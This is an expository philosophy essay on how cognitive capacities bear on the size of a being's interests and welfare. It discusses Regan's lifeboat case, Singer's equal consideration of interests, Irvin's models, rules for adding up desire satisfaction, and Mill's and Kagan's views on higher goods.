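# How cognitive capacities bear on the size of a being's interests and the amount of its welfare

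## Why cognitive capacities are thought to enlarge interests

In moral philosophy, a being has an interest in something if it would make the being's life go better or worse. A dog has an interest in food and in freedom from pain, even if it never thinks about either. Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly a life goes for the being living it, and any being that can have welfare is a welfare subject. Many philosophers hold that greater cognitive capacities, such as self-awareness, foresight, language or finer discrimination, give a welfare subject larger interests, so that a human typically has more to gain and lose than a dog. Philosophers have asserted this claim far more often than they have explained it. It bears on the ethics of medical experiments and farming, and on which animals a charity should help first.

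The usual test case is a lifeboat, which the American philosopher Tom Regan described in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Four normal adult humans and a dog are aboard a boat that can carry only four of them, and all five will die unless one goes into the water. Most people immediately say it should be the dog. That answer seems hard to reconcile with the view that animals and humans count equally. In *Capacities, Context and the Moral Status of Animals* (2004), the philosopher Sherri Irvin describes how critics use this conflict to try to refute the view. If a dog counts for as much as a human, they say, a rescuer would have to flip a coin to choose between them, or between a hungry pig and a hungry child, and few reasonable people would accept that.

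The critics usually target Peter Singer, the author of *Animal Liberation*. He is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, and his basic principle is the equal consideration of interests, which holds that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. In The New York Review of Books in January 1985, he described an experiment that would hurt either a human or a pig to the same extent. If the choice made no other difference, he argued, it would be wrong to pick the pig on the ground that a pig's suffering counts for less.

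The principle of equal consideration covers *similar* interests, and one passenger's interest in staying alive may be larger than another's, so the principle does not require tossing a coin to decide whom to save. Mark Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and ‘Who do you Save?’ Dilemmas*, distinguished equal treatment from the view that all lives are equally valuable, which the objection confuses. Only someone who holds the second view has to toss the coin, and Singer does not hold it. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer argues that our readiness to consider a being's interests should not depend on its abilities, but that what this consideration requires may well vary with them. American children need someone to teach them to read, while pigs may need only food, room to run and the company of other pigs. A being's abilities can therefore affect how large its interests are without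 affecting whether they count.

Regan reaches the same verdict from a theory of rights. He held that every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of the future and a welfare of its own, has equal inherent value and an equal right not to be harmed. All normal mammals past infancy qualify, including the dog. Regan still concluded that the dog should be thrown overboard, because he thought death would harm it less than it would harm a human. Abbate sets out the rule Regan applied, the worse-off principle, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*. Under this principle, when we must override the rights of either a few or many, we should override the rights of the many if the few would otherwise be left worse off than any one of the many would be.

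The rule compares one individual's loss with one other individual's loss and never adds losses up. Regan himself concluded, in a letter to The New York Review of Books in April 1985, that it would not be wrong to cast a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. Singer and Irvin both report that in the book the million dogs are cast overboard for a single human, but the change of number makes no difference on Regan's principle. Regan then added the converse, which people quote less often, that it would not be wrong to cast a million humans overboard to save one dog if death would harm each of the humans less than it would harm the dog.

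Because Regan refuses to add harms across individuals, even a million dogs would not outweigh the humans, and the same would be true of a million humans if dogs had more to lose. He favors the humans only because of the premise that death harms a dog less than it harms a human. In the same letter, Regan correctly pointed out that Singer did not dispute that premise.

Singer disputed nearly everything else. In The New York Review of Books, he asked why, if we may add up the opportunities for satisfaction within a life to rank it against another life, we may not also add them up across several lives. He suggested replacing the human with a chimpanzee, whose life presumably also holds more satisfactions than a dog's, and asked whether a million dogs must then drown to save one chimpanzee, or one rhesus monkey. He suspected that the original example relies on a prejudice that no amount of canine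 satisfaction could add up to a human's. In his reply to Regan's letter, he added a case in which a fatal virus strikes both dogs and humans, and only lethal experiments on some of the victims can save the rest. He argued that, by the lifeboat reasoning, scientists should experiment on a million dogs rather than on one human, an odd result for a theory that demands the total abolition of harmful animal research.

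The dispute over adding losses together affects how much each philosopher needs to know. Regan needs to know only that death harms the human more than it harms a dog, by any margin. A utilitarian also needs to know the margin, because at some number of dogs their combined loss outweighs one human's. Nobody can say whether that number is three or three million without some account of what makes the human's loss larger and by how much. The puzzle about Regan's own position also remains. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) discusses Daniel Kary's proposal that the human's possible experiences have greater intrinsic value, which is again a claim about how much the human stands to lose.

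Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, presents a recent version of the argument in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He imagines a rescue centre that can treat either an injured elephant or an injured ant. Equally strong interests have equal value in either animal, he writes, but the elephant may be able to suffer more intensely and for longer, and if so it has more at stake. Sebo leaves open whether that is true, and also sets out the rival view that no species has more at stake than another, because only the standards of its own form of life can measure how good a life is. He then compares ten elephants with ten million ants, a case that someone willing to add up interests across animals cannot settle just by believing that an elephant has more to lose than an ant.

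### What the shared premise leaves out

The utilitarian and the rights theorist agree that a being's capacities affect how much it can lose, but they explain this differently, and each gives more than one reason. Singer offered two in the 1985 review. The people in the boat may have a greater interest in living because continued life will benefit them more, or because they have plans and hopes that death would thwart, while the dog has none. Either reason can apply without the other, since someone with no plans might have thirty happy years ahead and someone with many plans might have only miserable ones.

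Regan at first measured the harm of death by the number and variety of satisfactions it forecloses. Steve Sapontzis objected that dogs have the same possible sources of satisfaction as people do. In a new preface in 2004, as Abbate recounts, Regan answered that rational beings have a further and higher source, the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices. With this answer, Regan moved from counting satisfactions to ranking them. Abbate objects that the answer ranks people who find their satisfaction in care and feeling below people who find it in abstract principle.

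Irvin put her finger on the gap in 2004. The relationship between capacities and interests, she complained, "is not well explicated". How exactly are capacities supposed to add to the number of a being's interests, or to their size? She found two steps that defenders of animals had taken without argument. One goes from greater capacities to more interests, and the other from more interests to a likelihood of more satisfaction. The second step is easy to miss, since a being can also have a great many interests that nothing ever satisfies. (She went on to test two models of the link herself, one built on finer discrimination and one on the appreciation of richer experiences.)

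Her complaint still has force, because the phrase "more at stake" covers at least five separate claims. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collects passages in which well-known philosophers make these claims, usually one at a time and in passing.

- A cleverer being may simply have more interests. Roger Crisp writes that human desires are more numerous and more complex than those of other animals.
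- Its interests may be more intense. Peter Vallentyne thinks that our cognitive capacities amplify both pain and pleasure, and Singer that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse would, because the human anticipates, remembers and understands what is happening.
- It may have access to better goods. Jeff McMahan holds that there are forms and peaks of well-being that beings with lower capacities cannot reach.
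- It may have a larger stake in its own future. Elizabeth Harman compares the sudden, painless deaths of a healthy adult and a cat. Both lose future happiness, but only the person loses plans, a say over the shape of a life and the chance to say goodbye.
- Or there may only be more ways to harm it. For Martha Nussbaum, a more complex form of life has more capabilities for misfortune to blight, and so can suffer more harms and different ones.

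How much each of these claims matters depends on the harm. In a painless death during sleep, the intensity of pain is irrelevant, and almost all that matters is the victim's stake in the future. For a burn that heals in a fortnight, the intensity of pain matters most and the stake in the future matters very little. The victim's access to better goods matters only if the burn keeps the victim from enjoying them. A being can also be open to more kinds of harm without any single harm being worse for it. A person can feel humiliation and a dog perhaps cannot, but this doesn't show which of them a burn hurts more. An argument that succeeds in the lifeboat case is therefore an argument about death, and its conclusion needs further support before it can be applied to pain.

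John Stuart Mill combined several of these claims in one sentence of chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), long before this debate began. He wrote that a being "of higher faculties" "requires more to make him happy". He thought it probable that such a being can suffer more acutely than one of an inferior type, and certain that suffering can reach him "at more points". Needing more to be happy could mean having more wants, or having wants that are harder to meet. More acute suffering is more intense, and the "points" are ways to be harmed.

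All three items on Mill's list are burdens, so the list gives no reason to think that the higher being has a better life. Mill conceded a little later that a being with low capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying them fully. His case for still preferring the higher life rests on a separate claim, that the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination are better in kind. That claim belongs with McMahan's point about peaks, and it needs its own defence because the observation that clever beings suffer in more ways does not support it.

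### Capacity, level and status

Writers on the subject often switch between several quantities without distinguishing them. A being's capacity for welfare is how good and how bad its life can go, over the whole life unless someone specifies a moment. Its welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at one time. Lifespan affects capacity over a whole life but not welfare range, so a tortoise might have a narrower range than a dog and still accumulate more welfare over a century.

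How well or badly a being's life can go depends on which possibilities we count. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* uses the example of a pig in a gestation crate on a factory farm. If a god freed the pig and gave her the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine, her life might go very well, but that possibility is no guide to how we should treat actual pigs. If we count only lives inside the crate, her life can only go badly, and we can no longer say that her confinement is a tragedy because her life could go so much better. The paper proposes counting only the normal variation among typical members of a species. Vallentyne makes a related distinction between capacity and potential. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, since they could learn, but only a few have the capacity to play it now.

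Moral status is how much a being, or its welfare, matters morally, as distinct from how much welfare the being has. A judgment about whom to save in the lifeboat case does not by itself show a difference in status. Suppose, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, that there is a much stronger reason to save a human from death than to save a rabbit. The two could still have the same status, because the human may simply stand to gain far more from being rescued. Some philosophers believe that status comes in degrees and multiplies the value of each unit of welfare, but even on that view a higher status does not give a being more welfare.

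Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which differ in how they link cognition to the amount of welfare a being can have. According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so cognition can enlarge a being's capacity for welfare only by changing what it can feel, how strongly, or for how long. Mill also counted the quality of pleasures, but many hedonists have not followed him. According to desire theory, welfare is the satisfaction of desires, so the amount might depend on the number, strength and complexity of a being's desires. According to objective list theory, welfare consists in having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship, love and virtue, whether or not they bring pleasure. This theory links welfare to cognition most directly, because some of these goods require particular abilities. An octopus, being solitary, plausibly never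 has friends. A theory that lists wisdom as a good therefore already allows for humans to have more welfare than frogs, whereas a hedonist who counts only felt pleasure and pain has to compare how humans and frogs feel.

*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* argues against avoiding the choice by treating welfare as a different thing for different animals, such as flight for birds and something else for fish. Flight is good for a bird because it leads to food, mates and safety, and a fish gets the same things by swimming. If these underlying goods are shared, a single theory of welfare can cover both animals, even if one of them cannot have some of the goods the theory lists.

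The mistake that does the most practical harm is inferring a being's level of welfare, or how well off it is, from its capacity for welfare, or how well off it could be. Suppose that chickens have a welfare range from −2 to +2 and cows a range from −5 to +5, on a common scale where zero is neither good nor bad. Suppose also that the average farmed chicken is at −1, halfway to its worst possible state, and the average farmed cow is at −0.5, a tenth of the way to its worst. Although the cow's range is two and a half times as wide, the chicken is worse off, and preventing a month of such a chicken's life would avert more harm than preventing a month of such a cow's.

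The ranges are still useful, but they give only the limits of each animal's welfare. The most anyone could raise the chicken's welfare is by 3, from −1 to +2, while the cow's could rise by as much as 5.5. A cow's welfare can also fall to −5, which is lower than any chicken's can. A decision depends on how much a given act would change each animal's welfare within those limits. In the lifeboat case, drowning deprives the human and the dog of the lives they would in fact have led, which may fall well short of the best lives they were capable of.

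## The view that greater capacities bring more interests

The simplest explanation of why a cleverer being would have more at stake is that it has more interests. Before attacking this idea, Irvin worked out how a capacity might produce an interest, in what she calls the discrimination model. On this model, a being that cannot tell two states of affairs apart cannot prefer either of them, and if nothing in its mind or body reacts differently to the two, it seems to have no stake in which one comes about. As its senses and understanding become finer, it can tell more states apart, form preferences among them, and so acquire more interests, which make more satisfaction possible.

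The model is attractive because it explains the larger stake without assuming that anyone's interests count for more than anyone else's. A person can care whether the local court is fair or corrupt, while a mouse cannot tell the difference. The model also applies within a species, for example to a violinist who hears that a string is slightly flat and a listener who doesn't. As Irvin notes, it leaves out a step, since being able to tell two things apart is necessary for preferring one of them but not enough. Someone who can distinguish two shades of gray may not care which one is on the office wall.

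She mainly objects to the inference that a being with more interests will have more satisfaction. A utilitarian values a future life by its expected utility, which weights each possible satisfaction or frustration by its probability, and having more interests might well lower that expected utility.

Suppose that a woman cannot taste the difference between potatoes, parsnips, yams and turnips, so any of the four will satisfy her interest in a nourishing snack. Over time her palate improves and she comes to prefer parsnips. She still has the interest in a snack, but on Irvin's view she also has an interest in the flavor of parsnips, which only parsnips can satisfy. If parsnips are rare where she lives, she will often go without them. If she then develops a taste for parsnips with a little fresh coriander, she will be disappointed even more often, because her new interests become narrower as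 her palate improves.

Her interest in a snack is as easy to meet as before, though. The new taste leaves her worse off only if an unmet preference harms her or if potatoes now please her less. Irvin thinks both are plausible. She adds a version in which the woman's body, without her knowing, becomes sensitive to a nutrient found in parsnips but in few of her other foods. An unmet taste for parsnips might do no harm if the woman never thinks about it, but going without the nutrient will damage her health regardless.

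Narrow interests may also be trivial. Irvin wants lentil stew rather than minestrone for dinner and vegan brownies rather than tofu cheesecake for dessert, and she sees no reason why satisfying these preferences should count for more than satisfying a cow's interest in munching hay. A defender of the view could sensibly weight interests by strength, so that a mild preference for lentils counts for very little. But the amount at stake would then depend on the strength of the interests as well as their number, and finer discrimination was supposed to explain only the number.

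She also doubts that new interests add to total satisfaction. As the woman comes to love parsnips, she may find potatoes and turnips less appealing, so that the same amount of satisfaction is spread over more interests. Irvin gives no evidence that this usually happens, and some people learn to love good wine without losing their taste for cheap wine. But her objection requires only that it could happen, since the discrimination model gives no reason to expect the opposite. This objection applies more widely than the one about frustration. If new interests merely divide up the old satisfaction, a discriminating eater gains nothing even when parsnips are easy to get.

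### Two beings and four ways of adding up

Whether a being with more interests has higher expected welfare can depend on how bad it is for an interest to be frustrated. In an invented example, being A has two interests, each with a 0.9 chance of being satisfied, and being B has ten, each with a 0.4 chance. All the interests are equally strong, and each satisfied one adds 1 to welfare. On average, A has 1.8 satisfied interests and 0.2 frustrated ones, while B has 4 satisfied and 6 frustrated. If each frustrated interest subtracts 1, A's expected welfare is 1.6 and B's is −2. If frustrated interests count as 0, A's is 1.8 and B's is 4. The two are equal when a frustration is about 0.38 times as bad as a satisfaction is good.

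By the same arithmetic, one more interest is worth having if its expected contribution to welfare is positive. If satisfaction adds 1, frustration subtracts f, and the chance of satisfaction is p, that contribution is p − (1 − p)f. When f is 1, this is positive only if satisfaction is more likely than frustration. A woman who finds parsnips on three days in ten would then lose an average of 0.4 a day by acquiring a taste for them. When f is 0, she would gain an average of 0.3 a day, and no new interest could leave her worse off unless it reduced what she gets from her other interests.

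Anyone who equates welfare with satisfied desires has to choose a rule for adding them up. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out four rules, each of which weights desires by strength. The rules give the following results for A and B, whose desires are all equally strong.

| Rule | What welfare is | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | The sum of satisfied desires | 1.8 | 4 |
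| Differentialism | Satisfied desires minus frustrated ones | 1.6 | −2 |
| Proportionalism | Satisfied desires as a share of all desires | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Anti-frustrationism | Minus the sum of frustrated desires | −0.2 | −6 |

B does better than A only under totalism, but some of the other rules also have odd results. Hemmerich describes Anna, whose depression has taken away every desire except the desire to lie in bed all day. She does lie in bed all day, so under proportionalism she has a perfect score of 1. Spaid (2020), in *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*, argues that desire theories generally face the same problem, because people with clinical depression want almost nothing and get nearly all of it. Being A gets its high score in the same way. A might be a contented tortoise rather than a depressed human, but both could have the same share of their desires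 satisfied.

Under anti-frustrationism, satisfying a desire only cancels the debit that the desire created, so extra interests can never make a life better. Singer once tentatively endorsed this rule, which he called the moral ledger. It can explain why thwarting someone's existing plans is bad, but it also implies that the person would have been just as well off never making any. Hemmerich argues against the rule with the case of Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free and could very probably escape through a tunnel. Another inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove the desire. Because the escape could fail and the pill could not, anti-frustrationism implies that the pill is the better choice, which seems absurd.

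### Whether a frustrated desire is a harm

If we set those two rules aside, the remaining disagreement is whether a frustrated desire lowers welfare or merely fails to raise it. Irvin observes that utilitarians disagree about this. R. M. Hare, who counted preferences, held that frustrating a desire is itself a harm. Classical utilitarians count experiences, so they think it is a harm only if the being feels frustrated or becomes less happy in some other way.

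The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that someone who wants a thing and doesn't get it has only missed an improvement. They would also have missed it if they had never wanted the thing, and nobody regards a missing desire as a harm. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, responds by comparing two cloudy days. On the first, a person doesn't care about the weather, and on the second, the same person wants sun. The first day is neutral and the second seems worse, so the second must be worse than neutral, and something about it must be bad in its own right.

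This seems to support counting B's six failures against its welfare, but people who want sun usually also dislike the cloud, and Heathwood comes to think that the harm comes from the dislike. He tentatively concludes that if getting what one wants is good, the corresponding bad is getting what one is averse to. In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley reaches the same conclusion from the principle that nothing can be bad in itself for someone who has no negative attitude towards it. His example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect and has trained hard, but lacks the talent. Jason's life seems tragic, and the obvious explanation is that he never gets what he wants. On Kelley's view, the failure is bad in itself for Jason only if he is averse to it.

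We can separate the two explanations by considering someone who wants something but does not mind going without it. Heathwood imagines a train passenger who hears a rumor that the company is giving away free beer. The passenger would love one but will not be at all disappointed if the rumor is false. It is hard to see how the false rumor harms this passenger. If it doesn't, then how much B's unmet interests harm B depends on how B feels about going without. A woman who would love parsnips but happily eats potatoes is no worse off for her new taste, but if it has made potatoes disgusting to her, she is worse off at nearly every meal.

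Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, argues that the harm from frustrating a desire can also vary from one desire to the next. He wants very much not to be covered in ants. He would be much worse off if someone spilled a bucket of them on him, but an ordinary ant-free walk to work does him hardly any good. Other desires do much more good when satisfied than harm when frustrated. In his illustrative figures, a mainly positive desire brings +5 when satisfied and −1 when frustrated, and a mainly negative one brings +1 and −5.

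These figures make a large difference to A and B. If all their desires are mainly positive, B expects 14 and A expects 8.8. If all their desires are mainly negative, B expects −26 and A expects 0.8. So knowing that some capacity gives a being eight more interests isn't very informative unless we also know how many of them are hopes and how many are dreads.

Heathwood argues that there could be, and probably are or were, simple creatures that perceive what is in front of them but cannot represent anything that is not the case. Such a creature can loathe a taste while tasting it, but it cannot find the absence of the taste appealing, because it cannot think of that absence. Heathwood uses the case to show that aversion is different from desiring that something not happen. The case also suggests that a more sophisticated being is open to a kind of disappointment that the simple creature escapes,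 since the simple creature can suffer from what is present but cannot long for what is missing.

### Counting desires and comparing their strength

All of these sums depend on knowing what counts as one desire. When the woman eats a parsnip, she satisfies her interest in a snack and her interest in parsnips. If those are two satisfactions, a better palate doubles the parsnip's value. The essay *desiring each good* (2010) discusses a similar overlap in an agent who cares about everyone's welfare in general and about Tom's in particular. It proposes leaving Tom out of the general concern so that his welfare doesn't count twice. By the same reasoning, the interest in a snack should cover only the nourishment and the interest in parsnips only the flavor.

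A being with enough imagination can also form desires that are already satisfied. Hemmerich describes Gertrude, who on turning 80 forms the desire to live past 70, and then the desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. Under totalism and differentialism, each new desire raises her welfare by its full strength, which is very hard to believe. This is a problem for the view that greater capacities bring more interests, because humans can form many such desires and dogs presumably cannot. Simply counting desires would therefore give humans an enormous advantage that nobody should rely on.

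Many philosophers count only desires for things a being wants for their own sake. This excludes the many desires for means to an end that foresight gives people, such as a planner's desires for bus fare and clean shoes. It doesn't exclude Gertrude's desires, since someone could think that a good life has to reach a certain length and want that length for its own sake.

Philosophers also disagree about whether gaining a satisfied desire benefits anyone. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, distinguishes proactive theorists, who think it does, from reactive theorists, who think that only the satisfaction of desires a person already has can be a benefit. On the reactive view, giving being A eight more interests and satisfying them all would do A no good, so anyone who thinks that greater capacities benefit a being by adding satisfied interests needs the proactive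 view. Dietz argues that every general formulation of the reactive view he considers has significant drawbacks. Desire theory also seems to imply that a person should be indifferent between satisfying an existing desire and replacing it with an equally strong one that is satisfied. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality.

The strength of desires is harder to handle than their number. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), nearly all desire theorists agree that a stronger desire brings a larger benefit when satisfied and a larger loss when frustrated, but they agree less about whether a desire's duration matters. Within one life, choices give a rough measure of strength. Pallies imagines a spirit who offers clear skies for a fee, and suggests that the amount a person would pay roughly indicates how much the person wants them.

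This method can't compare desires between two beings. The fee measures how much someone wants clear skies relative to whatever else the money would buy, but it provides no unit for comparing that desire with a dog's desire for a walk. We could assume that every being's strongest desire is equally strong, or that every being's desires add up to the same total strength. Under the second assumption, A and B might each have ten units of strength, with five for each of A's two desires and one for each of B's ten. A then expects 9 units of satisfaction and B expects 4, so A does better even if frustrated desires subtract nothing.

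The two beings' choices cannot settle which assumption is right, because each being's choices show only that being's own priorities. Heathwood holds that the desires relevant to welfare are felt attractions rather than mere dispositions to choose. If so, there may be a fact about how strongly each being is attracted to what it wants. But a defender of the view that greater capacities bring more interests then has to show that B's attractions are as strong as A's, and the number of things B can tell apart is no evidence of that.

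### New kinds of satisfaction

Irvin thinks that defenders have a better option, which she calls the appreciation model. Some capacities give a being access to kinds of experience it could not otherwise have. Nobody can take an interest in intellectual stimulation without a certain level of intellectual ability, and close relationships between people also depend on psychological abilities. The satisfactions of intellectual stimulation and close relationships may seem more intense and longer-lasting than others. They also seem to add to the total, since a love of Dostoevsky does not appear to make a ripe mango less enjoyable.

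These interests are also broad, in that they can be satisfied in many ways. Someone who wants company can make a new friend when an old one moves away, whereas a craving for parsnips can be satisfied only by parsnips. The abilities that give a being such interests also help it pursue them, because it can assess its surroundings, form a plan, and change it when something gets in the way. This raises B's chances in the calculation. If frustrations count −1, B overtakes A once each of its ten interests has a better than 0.58 chance of being satisfied.

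The model still has weak points. It relies partly on the idea that the new satisfactions are richer, which is close to Mill's disputed claim about higher pleasures. Irvin also admits that she can't be sure about the mango, because she doesn't know how one tastes to a being with no interest in love or literature. She quotes Edward Johnson's speculation that the availability of higher pleasures "may change everything", so that we can no longer have the lower ones or judge them. If he is right, the new satisfactions replace some of the old ones, and the worry about dividing up a fixed amount applies again.

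Irvin's central objection is that the model works only for a being that is free. Making a new friend or trying another route requires freedom to act. In confinement, the interests that come with higher capacities become a liability, because deep needs tend to accompany them. A person who cannot have close relationships may be miserable, which is much worse than missing out on a parsnip. Under severe constraint, a being with higher capacities is likely to be much worse off than it would have been without them. She concludes that higher capacities make a life more valuable only on certain assumptions about where the being lives and what it is free to do.

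### How surroundings change capacities and their worth

Freedom is one part of Irvin's broader argument about surroundings, which takes up much of the paper. Surroundings affect which capacities a being develops. War, famine or abuse in childhood can stunt a person's abilities, and people educate children to strengthen theirs. Surroundings also affect how much an ability is worth to the being that has it. Contestants on the television program *Survivor* spend forty days in the wild, building shelters, finding food and persuading one another not to vote them off. For many of them, physical dexterity and political skill matter far more there than at home.

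Animals under human control tend to do badly in all these respects. Farmers keep veal calves in enclosures that prevent them from moving, so that their muscles stay weak and their meat stays tender. A laboratory animal that grew up in the wild has abilities suited to a different environment, and it can't leave its cage to look for what it wants. People then judge how much satisfaction its future holds by its life in the cage, so their estimate is sure to be lower than for a free human.

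Irvin objects that such a comparison uses one wrong to justify another. Her example is women under regimes that deny them education and forbid them to leave the house without a male relative. This treatment may have stunted some of their capacities and left them with worse prospects of satisfaction than the men around them, but it would be outrageous to conclude that a rescuer should generally save the men over the women. A strict utilitarian calculation cannot count the satisfactions these women would have had without this treatment, because those satisfactions are no longer possible. Irvin suggests supplementing the calculation with an estimate of what the individual would probably have become in decent surroundings.

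This estimate depends on which surroundings we assume. Irvin imagines several generations of chimpanzees who learn sign language and tool use from humans and then from one another, and compares them with humans who grow up in severe deprivation. The chimpanzees might end up with more social interests than the humans and a better expected future. Irvin does not say whom to save in this case, but she takes it to show that we should think of capacities as arising from an individual and its surroundings together, rather than as something the individual has in isolation.

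Defenders of the link between capacities and interests can reply using several of Irvin's own concessions. She makes no claim about how large the effect of surroundings is, and accepts that genetic and developmental factors heavily constrain capacities. She grants that each individual has an inherent range, and that a normal mouse's range of intelligence probably does not overlap with a normal human's. She also allows that one ability is simply more valuable than another if it is at least as useful in every setting and more useful in some. Finally, she thinks fairer assessments are unlikely to reverse the usual verdict in the lifeboat case.

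A defender of this view could compare each being in good surroundings for its kind, much as the Rethink Priorities paper proposed counting only the normal variation among typical members of a species. The chimpanzees who sign would then be irrelevant, because no typical chimpanzee grows up like that. This works well for comparing humans with mice, whose capacities differ widely. It works less well for animals that mostly live on farms, because people may already have stunted the abilities of the typical member of the species.

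A defender can also distinguish having a more valuable life from having more at stake. Suppose that each interest of A and B has a 0.1 chance of satisfaction in a cage and a 0.9 chance outside it, and that each frustrated interest counts −1. Leaving the cage takes A from −1.6 to 1.6 and B from −8 to 8. B gains five times as much as A, and this ratio stays the same whatever disvalue frustration has, because that disvalue affects both beings in proportion to the number of their interests. Irvin may be right that B is worse off than A while both are confined, and in that case a painless death in the cage would deprive B of less. But if someone can open only one of the cages, B would gain more from being released, provided that its interests are as strong as A's and do not just divide a fixed amount of satisfaction into smaller pieces.

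## The view that greater capacities make better goods available

A being with no more interests than another might still have more at stake if better goods were available to it. Irvin's appreciation model relied partly on this idea. Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that only beings with higher faculties can have them. Kagan argues that people can have deeper relationships, greater achievements and more knowledge than animals can, and so have more to gain and to lose. Mill was a hedonist, so for him these things are good only for the pleasure they give, whereas Kagan relies on an objective list theory, on which they can be good in themselves.

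### Mill's judges

Mill was answering critics who had long called hedonism a doctrine fit for swine, and Thomas Carlyle, who had called utilitarianism a pig philosophy. Utilitarians usually replied that mental pleasures, such as those of poetry, last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones, so a life that includes them generally contains more pleasure. Mill accepted this reply but made a stronger claim, that some pleasures are more valuable because of what they are like, regardless of how long or intense they are.

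To identify these pleasures, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one pleasure, and not out of moral obligation, that pleasure is more desirable. It is higher in quality if they would keep it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature allows. The second condition is much harder to meet. Plenty of people prefer an hour of music to an hour of sunbathing, but far fewer would refuse to trade the music no matter how much sunbathing they were offered.

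Mill thought that people who know both kinds of life clearly would not give up the one that uses their higher capacities for any amount of the other's pleasures. Few humans would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is more satisfied. He concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". He added that if the pig disagrees, it does so because it knows only its own kind of life.

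The judges' verdict is supposed to be evidence that a pleasure is higher. As Roger Crisp explains in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), the verdict doesn't make the pleasure higher, just as reporting that a pain is intense doesn't make it intense. The judges can therefore be wrong, and there are several reasons to think they might be wrong about pigs.

The obvious objection is that no human has ever been a pig. Crisp concedes this, but answers that a human does most of the things a pig does, such as eating, drinking, sleeping, playing and having sex, and so has a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of a human's. That is probably true, but a human could meet that standard and still know little about a pig's life. For example, a human who enjoys food does not thereby know what food is like for an animal that lives largely by smell.

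The judge's preference may also reflect the judge's own capacities. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's remark that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can't estimate the attractions of a debauched life. He replies that many philosophers he knows enjoy physical pleasures perfectly well. But they enjoy them with their other human faculties intact, and someone who became a pig would lose those faculties.

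Mill's own explanation of the preference makes this problem worse. He held that human beings, once aware of their higher faculties, don't count anything as happiness if it leaves those faculties unused. He attributed their unwillingness to sink lower mainly to a sense of dignity, which he thought essential to the happiness of anyone who has it strongly. This explains why becoming a pig would be terrible for Mill, but it doesn't show that a pig's life is a poor one for the pig, which presumably has no sense of dignity. A person's refusal to swap lives shows what that person would lose in the swap, not how much each life is worth to the being that lives it.

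Mill also had to explain why some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Some, he said, are weak-willed. Others begin with noble enthusiasms but sink into indolence, and he believed they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they gave them up, so they no longer qualify as judges. This is no doubt true of some of them, but Mill offers no way to detect the loss except by the choice itself. If choosing the lower pleasure is enough to disqualify a judge, the remaining judges are bound to favor the higher one.

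The philosopher Jeff Sebo raises a more general worry about human intuitions in his review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*. He argues that people perceive happiness more easily in humans than in other animals, and that when an animal's happiness seems limited, they tend to blame its nature instead of its living conditions. For example, someone judging how happy a pig can be may well be imagining a pig on a farm.

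Even if we trust the judges, their preferences may not separate human pleasures from animal ones. Crisp would prefer the taste of the cappuccino at his favorite café to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, and reading philosophy to any amount of the cappuccino. The cappuccino is thus a higher pleasure than scratching but a lower one than philosophy. Enjoying a taste more than a scratch hardly requires a human intellect, so a dog might have higher and lower pleasures of its own.

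### Kagan's list

Crisp finds a gap in Mill's theory that leads towards Kagan's. Mill holds that nobility can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, but that a noble experience nobody enjoys is worth nothing. This leaves unexplained why nobility can't also add value to a life by itself. Mill simply insists that only pleasure is good. Someone less committed to hedonism can count knowledge, friendship and achievement as goods in themselves, and no longer has to show that a philosopher's pleasures are finer than a pig's.

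Kagan argues for this view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, quotes him as saying that a person is normally "incomparably better off" than a mouse and so loses incomparably more by dying. By "person" he means a being with certain higher cognitive capacities, whatever its species, so some great apes may qualify and newborn humans do not. Višak notes that "incomparably" here means only "very much", since Kagan places mice, dogs and people on a single scale.

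Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, report that the goods Kagan has in mind include "deeper and more meaningful relationships" and "greater and more valuable knowledge". Kagan thinks we should save a drowning person rather than a drowning mouse because a person's life usually contains more of these goods, and more valuable ones. He also thinks that a given amount of welfare counts for more when a person has it, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim.

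*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* distinguishes two ways one being can do better on such a list. It may have access to goods that the other cannot have, or it may be able to have more of the goods they share. An octopus plausibly has no friends, but a dog has strong attachments, knows its neighborhood and can learn to open a gate. Much of Kagan's comparison between people and dogs therefore depends on whether the goods in people's lives are "deeper", "greater" and "more valuable" than the same kinds of goods in dogs' lives.

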